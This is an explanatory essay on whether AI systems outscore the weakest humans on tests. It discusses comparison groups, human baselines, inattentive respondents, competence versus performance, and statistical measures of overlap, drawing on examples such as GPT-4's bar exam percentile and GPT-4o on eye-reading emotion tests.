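# Does AI Overlap with the Low End of Human Ability, and Is That a Discontinuity?

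## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) overlaps with human ability on a task when a system outscores some people but not others. People differ widely in how well they read, calculate, see and plan, so a system can overlap with human ability long before it outscores most people. It first outscores people at the low end, meaning the lowest scorers in a stated group, such as the bottom tenth of adults. Researchers disagree about whether AI has reached the low end, how fast it got there, and how much that matters.

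Take a reading test. A thousand adults, chosen to mirror a country's population, read notices, bus timetables and medicine leaflets and answer questions about them. An AI system takes the same test and scores higher than 100 of the adults and lower than the other 900, so it outscores one adult in ten. (The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that surveys adult skills, has made a comparison along these lines.)

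Fairly little follows from this result alone. The system got more answers right on that test than those 100 people did. Every one of them might still be better at adding up a bill or finding a set of keys, since a person who reads badly may be good at arithmetic and have excellent eyesight. Nor can anyone tell from one score whether the system improved gradually or suddenly, because last year's version might have scored one point less or close to nothing. The importance of the result depends on what people use reading tests for and what they would let a machine do once it passed one.

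### Three questions in one

The claim that AI has caught up with the weakest humans combines three questions: whether AI reaches the low end, and on which tasks; whether it got there suddenly; and whether getting there matters. Answering one does not answer the others. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a score of 200 points separates the lowest tenth of adults from the rest, and that four systems take the reading test once a year.

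| System | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Past 200 points? | Sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 185 | 192 | 199 | 206 | yes | no |
| B | 140 | 143 | 146 | 206 | yes | yes |
| C | 164 | 171 | 178 | 185 | no | no |
| D | 120 | 123 | 126 | 186 | no | yes |

A and B end on the same score. A gained seven points every year, while B had been gaining three points a year and then gained 60, which is twenty years of its earlier progress at once. D made the same leap as B and is still below the line, so a jump does not guarantee an arrival. (For C and D there is no arrival to describe yet, and "suddenly" can only refer to their progress so far.)

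The consequences of a score can also differ. In one country, employers hand their customer letters over to any system that scores 200 or more, while in another, nobody uses the test for anything. Each of the four histories could happen in either country, which makes eight consistent combinations. People in the first country also have a reason to monitor C years before it gets near the low end.

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity that is large compared with its earlier rate of progress. A threshold is a level at which the consequences, or the right description, change, even if the quantity rises smoothly through it. In the country where employers act on the test, 200 points is a threshold, and A passes it without a discontinuity. The clerks who lose their work in the fourth year will probably still remember the change as sudden, which is true of their job losses but not of the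 rise in the score.

### What the comparison consists of

Most of the systems in these comparisons are language models. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a sentence, and its predictions improve as it trains on more sentences. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) extends this method to the sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles. He writes each scrambled board and its solution as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols and trains a model to continue such sentences, so that predicting the next symbol amounts to choosing the next move. Commercial models start from the same principle but train on far more text. Many can now also process pictures and video, and work through a problem at length before answering.

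A language model becomes an agent when software, usually called a harness, lets it act, look at the result and act again. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test that gives agents multi-step personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and attempted fraud.

ShellBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Each task or question is a test item. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 522 items about things that people grasp at a glance. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Every item consists of an image or clip, a question, a reference answer and a list of criteria, and an answer counts as correct only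 if it meets all the criteria.

A human baseline is the score a sample of people gets on the same test as the machine. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, twenty annotators answered the items under the same conditions as the models and got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Part of the gap comes from how the team built the test. They kept only the 15.1% of 3,466 draft tasks that passed three rounds of review, and reviewers rejected any task on which people's answers diverged. People tend to score high on a test made of items they agree on. It is still a fair test of whether a model recognizes what people recognize, but it is poorly suited to finding human weaknesses.

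A baseline also reduces many people's scores to one average, which does not show their distribution, meaning how many people obtained each score. If the twenty annotators had each answered equally many items, an average of 93.1% would be compatible with one of them scoring 50%, below GPT-6 Astra, as long as the other nineteen averaged about 95.4%. So a gap of 40 points between a model and the human average does not by itself rule out overlap.

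To find out whether a system has reached the low end, one needs its percentile, the share of the reference population that scores below it. (The reference population is the group of people with whom the machine is compared.) For a score *s*:

$$P(s) = 100 \times \frac{\text{people who score below } s}{\text{people in the reference population}}$$

In the opening example, this gives 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10, so the system is at the 10th percentile of adults. If a thousand law students had taken the test instead, the same score might have put it at the 1st percentile.

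*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out what a proper comparison of AI with human ability requires, and a sample of twenty paid annotators falls well short of it. Testers run AI systems on tasks covering ten abilities, from perception to social cognition, and keep the test items private so that no model can have trained on them. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and place each system in the human distribution for each ability.

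### AI in late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI is ahead of almost everyone at some expert tasks and behind most people at some easy ones. During the year it solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) listed both in December and reported two further proofs, one of a 1957 conjecture about covering a solid body with smaller copies of itself. On 4 December OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a generalized form of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about four-dimensional spaces, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). On questions about everyday scenes, however, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's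 Sixth Sense* leaderboard in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 55.4%, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra was within the margin of error. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test, published on 25 November, in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. On ShellBench, which UA.News covered in November, the top agents failed more than a third of their attempts, and in 79.5% of the relevant cases they took no account of a child who needed picking up from school.

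The low end is still in dispute because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. People who judge AI by its mathematics will conclude that it passed the weakest humans long ago, but those who look at how it handles laundry will doubt that it has caught up with them. Training explains some of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same article covers new tests in which models were asked to design evaluations of AI, a job that calls for judgment. Researchers at METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that ran the tests, found none of the models' evaluations useful.

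Visual perception seems to be a separate weakness, so a model that is excellent at proofs can still misjudge a parking space. When Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, 53% came from misperceiving something visible, such as which way a person was facing, 41% from missing something the scene only implied, and 5% from faulty logic.

Some of the failures come from the equipment around the model. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which GPT-6 Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, then in 10 of 10 after researchers improved the control software without changing the model. On a subset of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.8% to 51.3% when it could work as an agent and inspect the pictures step by step. We also can't use a model's failure rate to rank it against people until people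 have tried the same task, because people make mistakes too, and plenty of adults have paid a bill twice.

Scores also go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported at the time. By July, Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2%, up from the previous best of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In the second harness, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

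ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, calls this a "step-function change". It may well be one, but more than the model changed between March and September. In April, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, which raised scores slightly. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when the only changes were that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The older model was therefore better at these games than its official score suggested, and some of the ability behind the apparent leap already existed in the spring.

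The same caution applies to the best-known evidence that AI sees worse than a child. *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark released in January, tests basic visual tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, below six-year-olds and far below the adult average of 94.1. In the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's yearly AI survey, the top model scored 50.6% on reading clocks with hands, against about 90% for people. In June, *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with 1,547 children in three countries and found that even the best models struggled to rotate shapes mentally and to complete grids of patterns. Newer models have since replaced those tested in *BabyVision* and on the clocks. The October results of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are better evidence that a visual gap persists, though they concern what a scene implies more than what it plainly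 shows.

### The main answers

One answer is that the range of human ability is narrow, so AI passes through it quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated this idea with a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touch. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* explains the reasoning before rejecting it. The argument is that all human brains share basically one design, so humans must sit close together among all possible minds, and a machine would be superhuman soon after anyone noticed that it was nearly human. There would be no long period when machines were employable but limited.

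The rival answer is that AI improves gradually through a wide range of human ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that on most tasks some people score at the very bottom of the possible range. The gap between the weakest person and the strongest is therefore large compared with the gap below the weakest. On this view, AI could outscore some people but not others for years.

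The third answer is that the comparison fails because machine abilities are arranged differently from human ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of linear models of AI progress, predicts that an AI system will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will make surprising errors even in domains where it excels. Someone who accepts this can still ask where a system stands on a reading test, how quickly it got there and who is affected, but can't use the result to place the system on a scale of general intelligence.

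## Which people count as the low end

On almost any task, some people score zero. In the most extreme example from AI Impacts, people in a coma fail at nearly every cognitive task. Scores tend to run continuously from complete incapacity to world-champion level, and even at recognizing a cat, some people do only slightly better than they would in a coma. Overlap with "some human" is therefore trivial. A program that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the items right on a four-option test, so it outscores everyone who can't take the test.

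What counts as "the low end" depends on who the people are, how hard they tried, and the conditions under which they and the machine took the test. Changing any of these can move the same machine from the bottom of the human distribution to the middle, or below everyone in it.

### One exam score, four comparison groups

The best-documented case is GPT-4's result on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test that law graduates in many US states take before they can practise. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The model is long out of date, but the argument over its percentile shows how much such rankings depend on the comparison group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, provisionally accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 and examined which test takers had scored lower.

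OpenAI did not document where its percentile came from, but the figure matches a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in stronger groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
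|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last step is simple arithmetic. Martínez modelled the first-timers' scores as a bell curve with an average of 287.6. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing the people who failed leaves 69 of every 100, and 31 of those 69 scored below GPT-4:

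$$\frac{62-31}{100-31} = \frac{31}{69} \approx 45\%$$

(The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher figure, about the 48th percentile.)

GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar exam candidates, the 1st percentile of July candidates and the 0th percentile of those who passed. Its score overlapped with those of people who take the exam, but not with those of people who qualify as lawyers. A licensing exam excludes the lowest-scoring candidates, so on that exam the low end of the profession starts at the pass mark. An AI can therefore spend years outscoring more and more candidates without outscoring any professional.

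The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The exact figures are open to dispute, since Martínez had to assume the shape of the curve and estimate its spread from pass rates. GPT-4's essay score is also uncertain, because its graders had no official rubric or training as bar examiners and compared its answers with sample answers whose scores are unknown. None of this affects the main point, because removing low scorers from a group lowers the percentile of anyone who outscored them.

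### Candidates for the comparison

Unlike bar candidates, most people who provide human baselines have not prepared for the test. They are often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Their scores depend on the test and on how they were screened. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects published human scores on AI benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, MTurk workers got 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the test's makers estimated that experts would get 89.8%. On ScienceQA, a science test, MTurk workers got 88.4%, but these workers had at least a high-school education and had passed qualifying examples. The paper labels both groups "Average Human". A model that scored 60% on MMLU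 would be far above that average human and far below the expert, but neither comparison would be enough to rank it against the weakest tenth of adults.

Many baselines include too few people to have a low end. The same collection includes two scores on the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and each comes from one person. A PhD student in computer science scored 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who represents top performers, scored 90%. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, uses larger groups of twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers. But the lowest tenth of twelve people is still roughly one person, whose score could be low because they slept badly.

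All adults are the natural group for everyday tasks, because nearly everyone has to read notices and work out prices. In practice, this means the adults a survey can reach and test. Researchers may also narrow the group on purpose. For example, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a baseline of adults with at least upper secondary education, which probably excludes many of the weakest readers. That is reasonable for describing what schooled adults can do, but we can learn little about the low end from it.

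If the question is whether a machine could do a job, the right comparison group is working professionals, and the low end is the weakest person still in practice. But professionals don't always work at professional standard. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a study that took 195 questions and physicians' replies from a Reddit forum and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Doctors may well answer less fully on a public forum than they would in the surgery, so the physicians' ratings mostly reflect how doctors write on Reddit.

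Children are a poor substitute for low-scoring adults. A six-year-old who fails half the items on a visual test may be typical for that age and will do better next year. An adult with the same score probably got it for other reasons and differs from the child in nearly everything else. Children's scores, like those in *BabyVision* and *LEVANTE-bench*, are useful for identifying skills that people acquire early and a machine still lacks.

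The test scores of people with severe impairments can reflect their access to the test more than the ability it is meant to measure. A blind person scores zero on a picture test, and someone who is paralysed may be unable to press the buttons. A machine can beat a zero without having the ability being tested. A blind person may still get a lot of use out of a system that describes scenes worse than most sighted people would, but no percentile is needed to show that it is useful. For everyday tasks, the best default is a representative sample of adults, provided the researchers also report whom they left out.

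### Inability and inattention

Choosing the right people isn't enough if some of them don't try. Suppose that 1,000 adults take a test of 50 questions with four options each. Of these, 920 pay attention and average 90%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The other 80 click at random and average 25%. A machine scores 60%.

That is 7.5 standard deviations below the attentive average, so in practice no attentive person scores lower. A random clicker gets 12 or 13 items right, give or take three, and has less than one chance in a million of reaching the machine's 30. The machine therefore outscores the 80 clickers and nobody else:

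$$P(60) = 100 \times \frac{80}{1{,}000} = 8$$

It is at the 8th percentile of respondents and has not beaten a single person who read the questions.

Clickers distort the low end much more than the average. They are 8% of the sample, but 80 of the 100 people in its bottom tenth. That tenth averages about 36%, which puts the machine 24 points ahead. Removing the clickers raises the bottom tenth's average to about 83%, which puts the machine 23 points behind, but it raises the whole sample's average only from 84.8% to 90%. A few careless respondents therefore do little harm to a study of average performance, but they may make up most of the data in a study of the low end.

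The 25% is realistic. On tests with nothing at stake, unmotivated people often answer too fast to have read the question, and their accuracy is close to that of random guessing, according to *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009). Researchers can catch many of them with a clock. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes a survey for which students received participation credit. Rapid guessing turned up in the bottom third of the class. The researchers treated any answer given in under five seconds as a rapid guess and calculated each student's response time effort:

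$$\text{RTE} = \frac{\text{answers that are not rapid guesses}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A common rule is to drop anyone below 0.9, which on the 50-item test above means anyone with more than five rapid guesses. The method misses a bored student who opens another tab for a minute and then clicks at random, because the delay looks like time spent on the question.

Attention checks are the other standard tool. They are simple items, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, that are mixed in with the real ones and that anyone who reads them will get right. How many people fail them depends heavily on the pool. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 experienced fact-checkers through Prolific and excluded only four. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested native speakers of twelve languages, also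 from Prolific, and excluded 39 of 519 people, about 7.5%, which is close to the 8% in the example.

But not all of those 39 were clickers. The researchers excluded people for failed attention checks, incomplete answers, and response times of less than a second or more than a minute. A slow reader could be excluded for exceeding the time limit even with every answer correct. Filters like this remove people who struggle with the task along with people who are careless, and those wrongly removed are likely to be at the low end.

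Some screening removes the low end by design. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which machines had by then overtaken people, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For six of the tasks, the benchmark's makers trained crowd workers and then admitted only those who scored at or above the median, which excluded roughly the lower half. The makers also took the majority answer of five workers, which hides individual scores. These methods are sensible for finding out whether a question has a clear answer, but a machine that falls short of such a baseline could still outscore many people.

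Low pay may have the opposite effect and lower human scores. Workers on one SuperGLUE task, a reading test called ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on the six tasks with screening. People scored 91.7 on ReCoRD and the best system scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low wage explains part of the gap, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for up to five hours, and only to people whose answers passed its quality screens, so participants had a reason to keep answering carefully.

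A low human score can also come from a bad answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 Prolific participants items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognizing supportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from a coin flip. One item was the remark that there was nothing wrong with the quotations or with discussing someone's art. The key marks it as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that had learned to match the key would outscore most people on this item, but that would not be a good reason to conclude that most people are bad at recognizing support.

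### Crowd workers who use AI

Since chatbots became common, careless participants have been able to copy answers from one instead of clicking at random. Copied answers pass most attention checks, and they give the participant a score close to the chatbot's own. On tasks the chatbot does well, weak respondents who use it disappear from the low end, so it appears to outperform fewer people than it really does. Capable people who rely on it for tasks it does badly are counted in the low end despite their ability.

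How often participants use AI depends on the platform and the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI help in under 10% of the responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, based on copying, pasting and other traces, but could not confirm individual cases. Disabling copy and paste made the MTurk data worse. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI.

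Direct observation gives a lower figure for Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on the platform and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of them. Slightly more than half of the assisted submissions involved questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind used in human baselines. Slightly more than half also involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not examine. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had forbidden AI. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since about three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, which the study could not measure.

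AI use by 1% of participants has little effect on an average, but it can distort the low end. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people, and if all ten would otherwise have scored in the bottom 100, a tenth of that group is missing. Use is also very uneven, with 5% of the workers producing 64% of the assisted submissions, so one baseline may include none of these heavy users and another may include several. Some studies avoid the problem by allowing AI use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* told its participants that they could consult the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Its baseline therefore measures people with access to AI, which may be what an employer wants to know, but it can't be used to compare people with AI.

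### Performance and competence

Carelessness is one of many reasons why people can score below what they know. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating object to fall. They still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands.

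Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

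Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines similarly fair, all with examples from the image classifiers of the time:

- Give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier take a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them grew so large that people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
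- Give people a machine's limitation. Classifiers labelled certain patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looked absurd until researchers made people choose from a short list of labels as well. People then agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each side. People recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to fail gradually, but the patches came from experiments on people. With patches chosen for machines, the machines failed suddenly too.

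Firestone argues for giving machines the same allowances that psychologists already give infants, chimpanzees and neurological patients. The same reasoning applies to people at the low end. A stroke patient who can't say the word "key" may still know what a key is for, so a machine that names the key has outperformed the patient at naming, but not necessarily at understanding.

Language models provided an example a few years later. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, such as "The dog that the boys who the teacher knows chase barks", where "barks" has to agree with "dog", nine words back. People did better than the models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while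 the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. The original study had shown that trained people beat unprepared models, which is a much weaker claim than that people beat models at grammar.

It is hard to say how much help puts people and language models on equal terms. A few examples in a prompt are less help than a training session with feedback, but a language model has also read far more text than any person. GPT-4's bar exam results are hard to interpret for the same reason. People take the exam closed-book, while Martínez remarks that a model trained on so much text in effect takes it open-book. But GPT-4's score also depended heavily on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice items right when simply asked to answer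 the question, and 79.5% when its instructions included sample questions with explained answers. Among people who had passed, that is the difference between the 48th and the 82nd percentile.

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and tools, whereas Firestone thinks a fair test sometimes requires different tasks. They have different aims. Identical conditions are right for someone deciding whether to let a system handle letters from customers, who needs to know how it performs under the conditions of the job. But someone who wants to know whether the system lacks an ability that weak readers have must first rule out the format as the cause of its failures, and should do the same for the weak readers.

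### What baseline studies report

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the articles compared the models with people, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. According to a summary by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Wei and colleagues concluded in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that the human baselines in model evaluations are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They recommend a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. In the Policy Lab's own data, most groups of people had scores on only two to four benchmarks, from studies that differed in sample size, incentives, time limits and access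 to tools.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI companies' model reports, lists what a report should include about its human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, their results, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. A company with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. To find the low end, a reader also needs each participant's score and the number of people the researchers excluded, with the reasons. Without those, a reader can't tell whether an average of 90% comes from the full sample or only from the people left after screening.

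## What it means for human and machine scores to overlap

With every person's score, researchers can compare the whole human distribution with the machine's. The machine has a distribution too, because a language model's output is partly random and it rarely gets the same score twice. Researchers can measure the overlap in several ways, and the results can differ. On the same data, one measure can be zero while another shows the machine outscoring one person in eleven.

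### Four measures

Suppose people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. A machine takes the test many times and averages 40, with a standard deviation of 5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

The percentile of the machine's average is the share of people who score below 40:

$$P = 100 \times \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_M - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right) = 100 \times \Phi\left(\frac{40 - 60}{15}\right) \approx 9$$

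μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation, and M and H stand for the machine and the humans. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its middle. The machine's average is at the 9th percentile.

The win probability is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the machine beats a randomly chosen person, with ties counted as half a win. For two bell curves it has a simple form:

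$$W = \Pr(M > H) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(M = H) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_M - \mu_H}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2}}\right) \approx 0.10$$

This equals the average of the runs' percentiles. It is slightly above 9% because good runs raise the percentile more than bad runs lower it.

The overlap coefficient uses the two density curves, which show how common each score is. It is the area under whichever curve is lower at each point:

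$$OVL = \int \min\big(f_H(x), f_M(x)\big)\,dx$$

It runs from 0, when the groups have no scores in common, to 1, when the curves are identical. In the example it is about 0.26.

The shift function compares the distributions quantile by quantile. A quantile is the score that a given share of a group falls below, and for each share *q* the shift function subtracts the human quantile from the machine's:

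$$\Delta(q) = Q_M(q) - Q_H(q)$$

The machine's 10th-percentile score is about 7 points below the human one (33.6 against 40.8). The gap widens to 20 points at the median and 33 at the 90th percentile because human scores are much more spread out than the machine's.

If the machine becomes more consistent but keeps its average of 40, three of the measures come apart:

| Machine's standard deviation | Percentile of its average | Win probability | Overlap coefficient |
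|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 9 | 10% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 9 | 9% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 9 | 9% | 0 |

A machine that scores exactly 40 every time outscores 9% of people, but its density curve has no width, so it shares no area with the human curve. The overlap coefficient also ignores direction. A machine that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5 gets the same 0.26 as the one that averages 40, although it outscores 91% of people. The overlap coefficient is a reasonable measure of how alike two groups are, but a poor measure of whether AI has reached the low end of human ability. The percentile measures that most directly, and the win probability is useful to someone who will get one run at random.

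### Spread between people and spread between runs

A subtler problem with the shift function is that it matches people who usually score low with the machine's unlucky runs. A person who scores 35 today will probably score close to 35 next week, but when the machine scores 35, its next score will probably be nearer 40. Matching the 10th percentiles of the two distributions gives the gap of 7 points, even though the machine's usual score is less than one point below that of the person at the 10th percentile.

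Confusing the two kinds of spread also makes samples look bigger than they are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, warns against treating repeated answers from one model as independent participants. All of them come from the same trained network. A hundred runs give a precise estimate of how that model does with that prompt, but little information about any other model or prompt.

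Even for a single model, extra runs may add less information than they seem to. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed 495 attempts per model, five at each of 99 coding problems. For the typical model, about three quarters of the variation was between problems and a quarter was between attempts at the same problem. A researcher who treats all 495 attempts as independent gets a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for the model's score on coding problems of this kind in general. For its score on those 99 problems alone, the same margin is about twice as wide as it should be.

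Changes in wording can affect a model's score far more than chance variation between runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track a person's false belief about where an object was. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was on a box instead of in it. Repeated runs of either version alone would have made the model look very consistent. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the statistical problem does not depend on the model. A researcher measuring how well a machine does a task has to vary the wording and report that spread separately.

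The average and standard deviation of scores on a leaderboard of 25 models depend on which models companies happened to release and testers happened to include. Nobody has to use the average model, so the best one is usually the relevant comparison.

These choices affect even the gap between two averages, which psychologists often express in standard deviations. The machine in the example is 1.33 human standard deviations behind. A common formula instead averages the two groups' variances (the squares of their standard deviations), which makes the gap 1.79. Under that formula, a more consistent machine with the same average would appear even further behind, although the same people would score above and below that average.

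### GPT-4o and the emotions in people's eyes

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, used a shift function to compare people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones. They gave it two tests in February 2025. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes, and the test taker picks which of four words describes what the person is feeling or thinking. The multiracial version (MRMET) has 37 colour photographs of a more diverse set of people. The human scores came from an earlier study of 17,680 people on the RMET and 9,295 on the MRMET. GPT-4o took each test 100 times, half of them after seeing ten solved examples.

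GPT-4o averaged 90% on the RMET and 83% on the MRMET, while people averaged 71% and 62%. The table compares the MRMET results by quantile. The last column uses GPT-4o's average score instead of its quantiles.

| Percentile of each group | People | GPT-4o's runs | Difference | GPT-4o's average minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 38% | 76% | +38 | +45 |
| 10th | 46% | 78% | +32 | +37 |
| 50th | 65% | 82% | +17 | +18 |
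| 90th | 80% | 87% | +7 | +3 |
| 97th | 85% | 90% | +5 | −2 |

On the RMET the differences followed the same pattern, falling from 40 points at the 3rd percentile to 4 at the 97th. GPT-4o clearly scored higher than people at the low end, even if some of the weakest human scores came from people clicking at random. The gap narrows towards the top mainly because people's scores vary so much, rising by 47 points between the 3rd and 97th percentiles, while GPT-4o's rise by only 14.

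GPT-4o's luckiest runs beat the score at the 97th percentile of people, but its average run did not. Akben and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o surpasses any individual on the RMET and MRMET, but their own data contradict this. At least one person got every RMET item right, while GPT-4o's best run got 97%. On the MRMET, the best person scored 97% and GPT-4o's best run scored 92%. A fairer summary is that GPT-4o's average score on the MRMET fell between the 90th and 95th percentiles of people.

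The RMET figures need more caution. The paper's summary gives GPT-4o's lowest RMET score as 84%, but the quantile analysis gives its 3rd percentile as 77%. These can't both be right, because the lowest score can't be higher than the 3rd percentile. The RMET photographs may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since the test has been around since 2001. Akben and colleagues think this unlikely for the newer MRMET. Neither test measures how well anyone reads a moving face in conversation.

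### Individual and pooled baselines

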